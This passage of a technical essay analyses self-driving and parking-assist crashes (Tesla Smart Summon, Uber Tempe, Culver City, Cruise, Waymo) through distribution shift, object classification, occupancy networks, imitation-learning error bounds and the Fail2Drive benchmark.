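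The height theory does not explain the crash by itself, because the car also had cameras. Tesla mounts its forward cameras at the top of the windscreen, and the jet was in front of them during the whole approach. The theory therefore also has to assume that the software either did not use the camera images to check for obstacles at that height or estimated the tail's position incorrectly, which is quite possible with cameras. If a person could recognise the jet in those images but a learned model could not, distribution shift is a possible cause. The crash may have required both a blind spot in the bumper sensors and a gap in the camera software's training.

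A third account blames the crash on where the owner used the feature. Tesla's manual restricts Smart Summon to parking lots and driveways on private property "where the surrounding area is familiar and predictable". Motherboard doubted that a tarmac full of expensive jets qualifies, probably rightly, though one could argue that part of the airfield was serving as a car park for the event. The owner therefore seems to have taken a risk Tesla had advised against. But this explains the crash only if the car would have coped inside the limits, and the manual itself gives reason to doubt that, since the shelf it mentions is something one finds in a garage at the end of a private driveway.

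The remaining explanation is that whoever held the phone wasn't watching the car. Tesla required a clear line of sight and told owners to watch the car, not the app. If the witness was right about the hangar, the owner probably had no clear view of the car. The car was moving slowly, so an attentive person would have had time to let go of the button, although Tesla warned of a slight delay before the car stops. The car also kept pushing the jet, which fits someone who could not see what was happening. This is the best-supported of the four explanations for why nobody intervened, but it doesn't explain why the car failed to avoid the jet on its own.

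Tesla's marketing weakens the case for blaming the owner alone. When the feature came out, the company recommended it to customers with "an overflowing shopping cart" or "a fussy child", as quoted in Axios' *Tesla's mixed messages on "Smart Summon" confuse the public* (2019). But Tesla also told these customers in its release notes to monitor the car at all times, which is hard to do while looking after a fussy child.

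### A trailer in Utah

Six years before the jet crash, another Tesla with nobody inside went under a raised object. On 29 April 2016, Jared Overton parked his Model S on a street in Lindon, Utah, behind a large trailer whose deck was about level with the middle of the windscreen. When he came back about five minutes later, the front of the car was under the trailer and the windscreen was smashed, according to Jalopnik's *Man Claims His Tesla Model S Crashed Into A Trailer*.

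Tesla did disclose a log in this case. The Verge, in *Driver whose Tesla Model S crashed while using Summon*, quoted a letter in which the company told Overton that a double press of the gear stalk had activated Summon. The car had sounded a chime and shown a message with a cancel button. He got out, closed the door three seconds later, and the car began to move three seconds after that.

Overton denied activating anything. He said he had stayed within earshot for at least 15 to 20 seconds and would have heard the impact. *Tesla Responds to Self-Driving Model S Accident Claims* (Courtney, 2016) reports that a worker from a nearby business supported his account. Tesla told Courtney that the car's top speed under Summon was 1.06 miles an hour, or about half a metre a second. At that speed the car would have taken about 20 seconds to cover ten metres, so whether the two accounts can both be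 true depends on how far away the trailer was. The log is better evidence of what activated the feature than Overton's memory, but Tesla chose which parts to release and had an interest in the answer.

Tesla also said publicly that the car might not detect obstacles that are "very narrow", lower than the front of the car or "hanging from the ceiling". Some reports merged this list with the letter. Newman, in *Tesla's Summon Feature Scrutinized After Model S Crash*, places it in a separate statement to the television station KSL, and The Verge traces it to terms that owners had to accept on the car's screen. As Jalopnik remarked, a trailer deck may as well be hanging from the ceiling for a car that senses only low objects.

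About a week later, Tesla changed Summon so that the driver had to confirm the direction of travel on the screen. The company did not link the change to Overton's crash, according to KSL's *Tesla releases update to its auto-park software after Utah crash*. The update made accidental activation less likely but did not help the car detect a trailer.

Trailers are common on American streets. If a summoned Tesla could drive under one, another could drive under a jet even if aircraft were not unfamiliar to it. The comparison is limited because the 2016 feature only moved the car in a roughly straight line and ran on earlier software and hardware. It still gives some reason to attribute the crash less to the type of object and more to its height off the ground.

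### How far the label fits

Two of the checklist's five questions have fairly clear answers. The right response had not changed, since a car should stop for a jet's tail just as it should for a wall, so this was not concept shift. The car was also very probably outside its stated limits, because of where it was and, if the hangar story is true, because nobody was watching it. It is unknown whether a recent update had changed the software, but there is no reason to suspect it.

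If Summon was active, the collision is evidence that the system failed either to sense the jet's tail or to represent it correctly, but it does not show which. If the software relied on the bumper sensors and the tail was above the area they cover, the failure was in sensing. If the cameras recorded the tail clearly and a learned model classified the path as free, the failure was in the model.

The input may well have been unlike the training data. The data could have had too few solid objects of any kind that start at windscreen height with open space below, rather than too few jets in particular. In that case, adding examples of raised trailers, shelves and half-open garage doors would help more than adding pictures of aircraft.

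To separate these possibilities, testers could take a Model Y with the 2022 software to an ordinary car park and summon it towards a plain board fixed at the height of the jet's tail, then a trailer deck, then a mock-up of the tail. If the car hit all three, the novelty of aircraft would explain little about the crash. If it hit only the mock-up, covariate shift would be a strong explanation. For now, covariate shift is only a reasonable hypothesis about the camera software. The evidence for a raised obstacle and an absent supervisor is better, and people who cite the crash as a plain example of an AI failing because it met something new are claiming more than anyone has shown.

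### The inquiry into Summon's successor

Jones's *Futuristic Tesla summoning feature faces roadblocks* reports that NHTSA was already gathering information about Smart Summon in 2019, when owners had used it more than 550,000 times within days of its release. The formal inquiry came much later and mainly concerned the next version, Actually Smart Summon. Tesla released that version in September 2024, according to Hope's *Tesla Rolls out Improved Self-Driving Parking Tech* (2024). It works over a longer distance than Smart Summon and shows live pictures from the car's cameras in the phone app.

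On 6 January 2025 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24033, covering an estimated 2,585,000 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening summary from its defects office, cites one complaint and at least three media reports of cars that hit posts or parked vehicles under the new version. It also cites 12 complaints about similar crashes with the old version. In several cases users said they had too little time to react. Tesla had not reported any crash with either version under the federal crash-reporting order, which applies to publicly accessible roads. Many collisions involving a feature meant for private property can therefore go unreported under the order, and a crash on an airfield might also go unreported.

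When NHTSA closed the inquiry on 3 April 2026, it had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and no injuries. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) compares this with "millions" of Summon sessions. Even with only two million sessions, the rate would be about one known incident in every 12,600. The true rate is probably higher, since people do not report every minor scrape, but nothing in the record suggests serious harm.

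The obstacles were mostly parking gates, adjacent parked cars and short bollards. These are common in car parks, where the feature was designed to be used, so neither unfamiliar objects nor use in the wrong place obviously explains most of the incidents. They typically happened early in a session, while the car was manoeuvring close to something and the user lacked a full view around it in the app. Tesla says in *Summon*, its instructions for the new version, that the car cannot detect obstacles in the cameras' blind spots near the front wings. A low bollard in a blind spot is a sensing problem, as a jet's high tail is for a bumper sensor. For the other collisions, the agency's summary does not separate the car's failures from the user's.

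In two crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras, the software did not detect the blockage, and the car drove into an unoccupied parked vehicle. The users could have seen in the app that a camera was covered, but they did not stop the car. The covered cameras were a sensing failure. The software's failure to detect the blockage was more worrying, because it is responsible for detecting when its view is blocked. The same issue arises with FSD in poor visibility.

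Tesla sent out six software updates during the inquiry. Four, all in January 2025, dealt with detecting blocked cameras, including those blocked by snow or condensation. The fifth came in February, after a car had failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit. It used an occupancy network to reconstruct nearby objects more accurately. The sixth, in November 2025, added detections from a separate network.

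The agency said it closed the case because the incidents were few and low in severity. It did not say that the updates had solved the problem, and it stated that the closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist". The February update might help with raised objects as well as gates, because an occupancy network can in principle mark the space under a shelf as free and the shelf itself as solid. Tesla has not claimed that the update does this, and its instructions for Actually Smart Summon still list "very high objects such as a shelf" as something the car may not stop for.

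## Objects the system has no category for

A standard object detector sorts the objects it finds into a fixed list of classes, such as vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle. Engineers choose the list before training, and the people who label the training images mark only what is on it. If an image shows a sofa in the road, nobody draws a box round it, so the training program counts that patch as background, which makes the detector slightly more likely to ignore sofas.

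In a common design, the network gives each candidate region of the image a raw score $z_k$ for every class $k$, including background, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an unlisted object scores 2.0 for vehicle, 1.8 for bicycle, 0.5 for pedestrian and 1.0 for background. The shares are about 41, 34, 9 and 15 per cent. If the software picks the class with the largest share, it labels the object a vehicle. If it reports an object only when one class reaches 50 per cent, it reports nothing. If the object turns slightly and the bicycle score rises to 2.2, bicycle leads vehicle by 43 per cent to 36 and the label changes. The detector can miss the object, mislabel it or keep switching between labels because its list has no correct class for the object.

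Misclassifying an object usually causes problems later, in prediction and planning. Prediction software uses the class to forecast what an object will do, since vehicles tend to follow their lanes and pedestrians may step off the kerb. A wrong class leads to a wrong forecast, and the planner then leaves no room along the object's actual path. Engineers can add a class called "other", but this helps only if the prediction and planning software handles such objects sensibly.

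### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is one of the most complete public accounts of a driving system failing. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour with a human operator in the driver's seat. The system recorded no fault in the car's lidar, radar or cameras.

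The software had four labels for objects: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the label affected the software's prediction of an object's movement. The software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It predicted that an "other" object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It assigned no destination to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but it could predict the person's path from their measured movement as long as the label stayed "pedestrian". Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and restarted tracking.

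| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continuing along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continuing along the next lane |
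| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

Uber's software never labelled her a pedestrian. The sensors were locating her for most of this time, but the software kept discarding her earlier positions. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 8.4 metres in 5.6 seconds, about the width of two lanes on that road. A crude tracker that extended a line through her last few positions would have shown well in advance that she was heading into the car's lane, whatever label she had.

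Uber worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency, and then to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 27 to stop at its permitted maximum of 7 m/s². Braking at that rate immediately would still have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to about 17. By then the software had correctly forecast a collision, so the missing category doesn't explain why the car failed to brake.

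Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the revised software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The replay suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information to brake earlier, but it can't show which change was responsible for the improvement, because the new version also included other changes.

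Volvo's own emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because its radars and Uber's could interfere with each other. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

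Distribution shift explains at most part of this failure. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber had prepared them for this. The classifier may have had few examples of people pushing bicycles at night, in which case covariate shift would help explain the unstable labels. But Uber's engineers chose to discard the tracking history and not to account for jaywalking, and more recordings would not have changed either choice.

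### The fire engine in Culver City

Eight weeks earlier, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had hit a fire engine on a freeway in Culver City, California. The fire engine was responding to a collision on the other side of the freeway and stood diagonally across the carpool lane with its emergency lights flashing.

NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash. The Tesla was following a larger vehicle at about 21 miles an hour. Three to four seconds before impact, that vehicle moved right to avoid the fire engine. The Tesla no longer detected anything ahead, so it accelerated towards the 80 miles an hour the driver had set. It detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning, then hit the fire engine at 31 miles an hour. Nobody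 reported an injury.

If the acceleration was steady, the engine was about 35 metres away three seconds before impact. At 21 miles an hour, a car needs less than seven metres to stop under firm braking, so there was plenty of room to stop at that point, but not enough by the time the warning came.

Any reasonable list of object classes includes fire engines, at least as trucks. But the one in this crash was positioned unusually, stopped at an angle in a fast lane, and the vehicle ahead of the Tesla had hidden it until late. Tesla told investigators that automatic braking needed the radar and the camera to agree, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. A fire engine seen at an angle fits that description, but the camera data were not available, so the investigators could not check how the camera software had classified it, if at all.

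NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives another, simpler explanation. Overpasses and bridge supports send back radar echoes that look like stationary obstacles. To avoid braking for bridges, manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking when only the radar has detected something stationary. A system built this way can fail to stop even for a familiar class of object.

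The 2026 report suggests that equipment newer than that of 2018 still had the problem. It covers two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stopped cars at over 70 miles an hour and killed three people. In San Antonio, the stopped Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds, so the crash did not happen because the Honda came into view too late. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera system detected a stopped Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to brake. Both crashes happened at night, and neither driver was paying proper attention.

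Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect systems of this generation to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at motorway speed. The crashes therefore reflect a known limitation in a common situation rather than a novel one. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to brake automatically to avoid stationary vehicles at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour. The standard also covers pedestrians, but a car could meet its braking requirements without responding to a sofa in the road.

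### A bus that bends and a pickup that faces backwards

Driverless cars have had related failures with objects they did detect. On 23 March 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, ran into the back of a San Francisco bus at about 10 miles an hour. According to The Robot Report, the bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint.

According to the recall, as quoted by InsideEVs, the software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. Once the bus was in the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus slowed down, but the software kept predicting that it would move forward, based on how it expected the hidden front section to behave, and the car braked too late. Unlike the software in Tempe, which had discarded what the sensors measured a moment before, this software relied on a forecast for the hidden front section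 even though the rear section was visibly slowing down.

Cruise (2023) attributed the collision to its prediction of how articulated vehicles move in rare circumstances. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, so if the training data lacked anything, it was probably this sequence of movements. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise reported one collision from the fault and judged that an update installed two days later would prevent another. This is the company's own judgement and covers only one scenario. The recall covered 300 units, and NHTSA (2023) lists two software versions from that January and February as affected. An earlier software change may therefore have introduced the fault, although the recall does not establish that.

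Waymo's case is closer to true novelty. On 11 December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle, so that it straddled a turning lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo recalled the software in February 2024, explaining that the mismatch between the directions of the pickup and the tow truck had led its cars to mispredict where the pickup would go. Vehicles usually travel the way they are pointing, but a towed vehicle may not. The second collision also shows a weakness of fleets, since cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, where two human drivers might well have reacted differently.

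The five questions from the checklist give these answers:

| Case | Unlike the training data? | Sensed and represented correctly? | Different response needed? | Outside stated limits? | Software changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Unknown; such crossings were foreseeable | Located, but mislabelled | No | No | No sign of it |
| Tesla, Culver City | The engine no, its position perhaps | Not until 0.49 seconds before impact | No | Suitable road, but the manual warned of this situation | No sign of it |
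| Cruise, San Francisco | The bus no, its movements perhaps | Located, but movement mispredicted | No | No sign of it | Possibly |
| Waymo, Phoenix | Probably | Located, but movement mispredicted | No | No sign of it | No sign of it |

Covariate shift is the leading explanation only for the towed pickup. In Tempe, San Francisco and Phoenix, the cars had located the object, and the decisive error was in predicting where it would move next.

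### Oversight or algorithm

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object to technical explanations of this kind. They compared the categories of AI accident proposed by Amodei and colleagues with real incidents, including the Tempe crash and a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck. Journalists had concentrated on the engineering, such as the unrecognised pedestrian in Tempe and the white trailer that the Tesla did not distinguish from the sky. Raji and Dobbe argue that both products were in effect on public trial, so their makers should have expected them to fail. In their view, the important problem was the lack of adequate safety measures for those failures.

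The Tempe investigation offers plenty of support for this. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The company had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

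The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Uber crash. It blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for several contributing factors, including poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, so Raji and Dobbe overstate the finding when they describe that culture as the official cause. The probable cause doesn't mention the algorithm either, so this correction gives little reason to treat the algorithm as the main cause. In Culver City, too, the agency blamed the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, his use of it against Tesla's guidance, and a design that let him disengage from driving.

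The technical account explains why the car needed someone to intervene, and the oversight account explains why nobody did. Which deserves more weight depends on the kind of system. In a test car or a Level 2 car, a human is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, so managing that person badly is a cause in its own right. The Cruise and Waymo cars had no driver, so the software's error led directly to the collision, and any organisational failure must lie in how the company designed and tested the software.

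The two accounts also overlap, because better oversight would have included finding the technical fault. A competent safety review at Uber could have learned from the design what would happen to a pedestrian's track when the system changed her label. The NTSB made a similar connection when it found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk of a limitation it could anticipate.

### Asking whether space is filled

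An alternative to classifying objects first is to use an occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small cells and predicts whether anything fills each one. A space 80 metres square and 6.4 metres high, divided into 40-centimetre cubes, has 640,000 cells.

The network extracts features, such as edges and textures, from the images of all the cameras, and from lidar if the car has it. It then assigns these features to positions in three-dimensional space, often combining data from several moments so that the car's movement helps to reveal depth. For each cell $i$, it outputs a probability $o_i$ that the cell is occupied. Some networks also output a class label or a speed for each cell. The planner then rejects any path on which the car's body would pass through a cell that is probably occupied.

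For training, engineers need to know which cells really were full. They can work this out from lidar scans and human labels, setting $y_i$ to 1 for a full cell and 0 for an empty one. A typical measure of error over $N$ cells is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log o_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-o_i)\big].$$

This formula does not include an object's class, so a cell filled by a sofa has the same target as a cell filled by a car. The network can learn from both that the space is blocked.

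For obstacles that ordinary detectors fail to recognise, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving*, recommend determining the geometry before identifying the object. Their examples include two-section trailers, overturned vehicles, gravel and rubbish. They mention that MotionNet, an earlier grid-based model, detected disabled people even though it had no category for them and did not classify them as pedestrians. Some researchers have instead tried to teach detectors to recognise objects in general, but according to Shi and colleagues this works only when the unknown object resembles known ones and is not badly hidden.

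Tesla presented its version at a computer vision conference in June 2022. Ashok Elluswamy described it as the company's approach to "general obstacle detection" in posts that Teslarati (2022) reproduced. He argued that the usual alternatives, such as marking which pixels of the image show free space or estimating a depth for each pixel, had many problems. Marking free space fails with a raised trailer because the ground under the trailer is free, and a car that plans only by the ground will drive under it. A three-dimensional grid can show both the gap and the trailer above it, and could have done the same for the parked jet's tail.

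Elluswamy also said that the network's predictions were helping to prevent about 40 crashes a day by drivers who had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. The figure is Tesla's own and concerns drivers' mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how well the network detects unfamiliar objects.

A static grid would not have solved the problem in Tempe, because until about 1.5 seconds before impact the pedestrian was in the neighbouring lane and the grid would have shown the car's own lane as clear. The software also had to detect that the filled cells were moving sideways. Newer networks predict how fast and in which direction the contents of each cell are moving, which engineers call occupancy flow. Shi and colleagues argue that this is more reliable than calculating speed by matching an object from one frame to the next, the step that failed each time Uber's software changed the pedestrian's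 label. Flow might also have helped the Cruise car, because the visible rear of the bus was slowing down.

### Occupancy is learned too

An occupancy network is also trained on examples, so it can still fail on unfamiliar surfaces or shapes, rather than unfamiliar categories. It may mark a glass panel, a thin cable or a pale trailer against a bright sky as empty space if it has learned from too few surfaces like them. This is probably a smaller problem, since a sofa and a van both have solid, textured sides, and a network can learn about one partly from the other. However, the standard scores do not establish whether it is smaller.

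The usual score for one class is the intersection over union, which is the number of cells that the network and the correct answer both assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. Benchmarks average these scores across classes. Suppose a benchmark has 16 named classes and a seventeenth for everything else. A network that missed every unlisted object would lose at most one seventeenth of the maximum score, or about six percentage points. It could still rank above a network that found those objects but was slightly worse at each of the named classes. Developers who care about unknown obstacles therefore need to report the seventeenth class separately, and preferably test with objects that were absent from training.

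Lidar reduces the dependence on learning because it measures surfaces that a camera-only network has to infer. However, Shi and colleagues note that strong reflections can produce "ghost" points where nothing exists or make objects look larger than they are. Software therefore has to determine which points are accurate, because a car that stopped for every return would be unusable.

The later stages of the software also have to act on what the lidar detects. The lidar on Uber's car detected the pedestrian 5.2 seconds before the crash. In Fail2Drive, a simulator benchmark from 2026, some recent end-to-end models showed the same weakness, ignoring obstacles that were clearly visible in their lidar data.

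## Copying human driving: compounding errors, shortcuts and measured failures

When a driving model does not react to an obstacle that shows clearly in its own lidar data, the cause is usually its training, which rewarded it for reproducing what a human or another expert driver did. This training has two known weaknesses. The model's own mistakes take it into positions that are missing from the recorded driving, and the model can learn to respond to something that coincided with the driver's reason for acting instead of the reason itself.

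### How a small error grows

Suppose a model learned to keep its lane from careful drivers who were hardly ever off-centre. At each step it makes a steering error worth one centimetre, and it also multiplies whatever offset it already has by a factor $a$:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + 1\ \text{cm}.$$

If the model corrects 5 per cent of the car's offset at every step, $a$ is 0.95 and the car settles 20 centimetres from the centre. If the model steers slightly wrong when the car is off-centre, $a$ might be 1.02. After 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second, the car is then 3.1 metres from the centre, most of a lane's width. The two models could score almost the same on the recordings, because the recordings contain few examples of a car coming back from the edge.

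In the fog example, the city determined $Q$, the distribution of scenes in use, regardless of the model. Here $Q$ depends on the model $f$, because each action the car takes changes the next scene. This is covariate shift, since the right response to each scene stays the same. But a car can cause it even on the street where its training data was collected, in the same weather.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the model picks a different action from the expert at a given step, measured on the situations the expert meets. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The total cost $J$ of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

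$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The reasoning is short. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most $\varepsilon$, and there are $T$ steps on which it could fall. After the mistake the model may be somewhere it knows nothing about, so in the worst case every remaining step, up to $T$ of them, has the full cost of 1.

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, or 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound on the extra cost is $0.0001 \times 1{,}000^2 = 100$, out of a possible 1,000. If each mistake added cost only on the step where it happened, the bound would be $0.0001 \times 1{,}000 = 0.1$.

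A model that never recovers from its first mistake can come close to that worst case. It has a 9.5 per cent chance of making a mistake within 1,000 steps, and on average about half the drive remains when it does, so the expected number of bad steps is 48 per drive. Most real steering errors are recoverable, so the bound is a poor forecast of what a particular car will do, but it shows how badly a model with a low error rate on recordings could still drive.

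### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The expert drives first, and engineers train a model on the recording. Then the model drives, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in every situation it reaches. The engineers add these pairs to the data, retrain on everything collected so far and repeat. At the end they keep the version that performs best in validation. In early rounds the expert can drive part of the time, because a poor first model reaches situations that a later one never would.

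For a model trained this way the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the situations the model itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can undo a mistake at once, $u$ is about 1 and the bound in the example is 0.1 instead of 100. If recovery takes 20 steps that each add 1 to the cost, the bound is 2. If the mistake is a collision that nobody can undo, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 100 again.

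Comparing 100 with 0.1 also assumes that the model has the same error rate $\varepsilon$ in both cases. A learner gets into stranger situations than an expert does, so that rate is harder to achieve in them, and DAgger can take many rounds to approach it.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it beat earlier methods. It is harder to apply on public roads, because someone has to let an unfinished model make mistakes there, and a person watching a clip afterwards has to judge how far they would have turned the wheel without having felt the car move. Developers therefore use approximations. Waymo, for example, flags poor moments in driverless trips and adds a better alternative to the training data. This follows the same logic, because the examples come from positions its own software reached.

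### When the growth disappears, and when it gets worse

The quadratic bound does not imply that plain copying, or behaviour cloning, is inherently worse than methods that consult the expert again, though many researchers read it that way for over a decade. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed this by analysing training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the action the expert took. With this loss and enough recorded drives, the chance that the model departs from the expert at any point in a drive becomes small, and longer drives need not require more recordings. A departure can cause errors for at most the whole drive, so the extra error grows with $T$ and not with $T^2$.

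The two results are compatible. Ross and Bagnell took the error per step as given, while Foster and colleagues asked how many recordings are needed to make it small. Suppose the recordings reduce the chance of any departure from the expert in a 1,000-step drive to 1 per cent. The extra cost is then at most $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$. The older formula gives the same answer, because 1 per cent per drive is an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00001 per step. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse relative to the expert as the tasks got longer.

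The result has conditions, and human driving fits some of them badly. It requires one policy for all time steps, which driving models have. The main theorems also assume that some model in the candidate set can reproduce the expert exactly. A driver who slows down after hearing a siren is responding to something the cameras did not record, so no function of the images can reproduce that decision. The linear growth also requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, but human drivers vary. When a van blocks half the lane, one driver waits and another pulls out. Foster and colleagues prove that with an expert who varies, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though it disappears if deviations are easy to recover from. They accept that copying is probably unstable in practice and that consulting the expert again probably helps, but they argue that existing theory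 is too coarse to explain why.

A steering angle is a continuous number, so a model never matches the driver's angle exactly, and counting mismatches doesn't show how well it copies the driver. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and too few recordings for the learner to tell which system it is in. Each expert's corrections stabilize that expert's own system but destabilize the other. A smooth, deterministic copy therefore destabilizes at least one of them, which corresponds to an $a$ above 1 in the lane example. In their simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than every learned policy.

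Simchowitz and colleagues built their example to be hard, so it is not evidence that errors grow this way in ordinary lane-keeping. They also identify remedies that engineers can use. A model can commit to several actions at a time, or it can draw its action from a learned random process, as diffusion policies do. Plain copying also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of positions. Recordings of drivers who stray a little and come back are therefore better training data than recordings of very tidy driving. If the system is unstable to begin with, they show that no method relying on recordings alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

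### Learning the cue instead of the reason

A driver following another car brakes because the gap is closing, at about the same moment as the brake lights ahead come on. One network might learn to brake when red lights appear, and another when the gap shrinks quickly. They produce the same controls on nearly every recorded clip, so their training errors are almost the same. The first network has learned a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right action in the training data but isn't the reason for it. It will fail to brake behind a car with broken brake lights.

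In causal confusion, one kind of shortcut, the model relies on a cue that is often a result of the driver's own earlier action. Suppose the network also receives the car's recent speed. At ten examples a second, a car that waits 30 seconds at a red light yields 300 training examples, and in 299 of them the right action is to repeat the previous one. A model that always repeats its last action is therefore wrong on only one of the 300, but on the road it would never move off. An open-loop test would miss this failure because the recorded car moves off whatever the model does.

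Extra information can therefore make a copying model worse. In their simulator study of changed conditions, Mallak and Maalouf gave one of their models the last 16 frames of video instead of one. Its average success rate in unfamiliar conditions was 49 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the single-frame version. In the conditions it had trained on, its success rate was 61 per cent, compared with 100 per cent. They suspect the cause was the way the model combined the frames. Causal confusion would also produce this result, but they did not test for it.

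More recordings of the same kind do little to correct a shortcut, because the brake lights and the closing gap still occur together in them. Engineers need examples in which one occurs without the other, both to train a model and to test which one it uses.

### A hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applies that principle in a test built on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator widely used in research. Older CARLA benchmarks mostly test models on the kinds of scenario they trained on, so a high score may reflect memorization. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes, about 219 metres long on average. One route in each pair uses only standard CARLA material. The other has the same location and traffic but adds one change from 17 new classes of scenario. For example, a zebra replaces a pedestrian, or a parked car stands at an odd angle.

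The researchers ran seven learned models, three times each. They recorded the success rate and a driving score that takes off points for infractions, and combined the two into a harmonic mean,

$$\mathrm{HM} = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{DS} \times \mathrm{SR}}{\mathrm{DS} + \mathrm{SR}},$$

which is low if either one is low. The success rates were as follows.

| Model | What it receives | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative loss |
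|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras; uses a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera; uses a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
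| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | Exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The seven learned models lost an average of 22.8 per cent of their success rate, relative to their results on familiar routes. SimLingo, for example, fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent, a drop of 24 percentage points, or 31 per cent of its original rate. A small loss does not always mean that a model drives well, since Orion lost the least but failed almost half of the familiar routes.

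PlanT 2.0's performance dropped more than any other model's, even though it gets the true position of every object from the simulator. Perception errors therefore cannot explain its failures, which makes its row the most informative.

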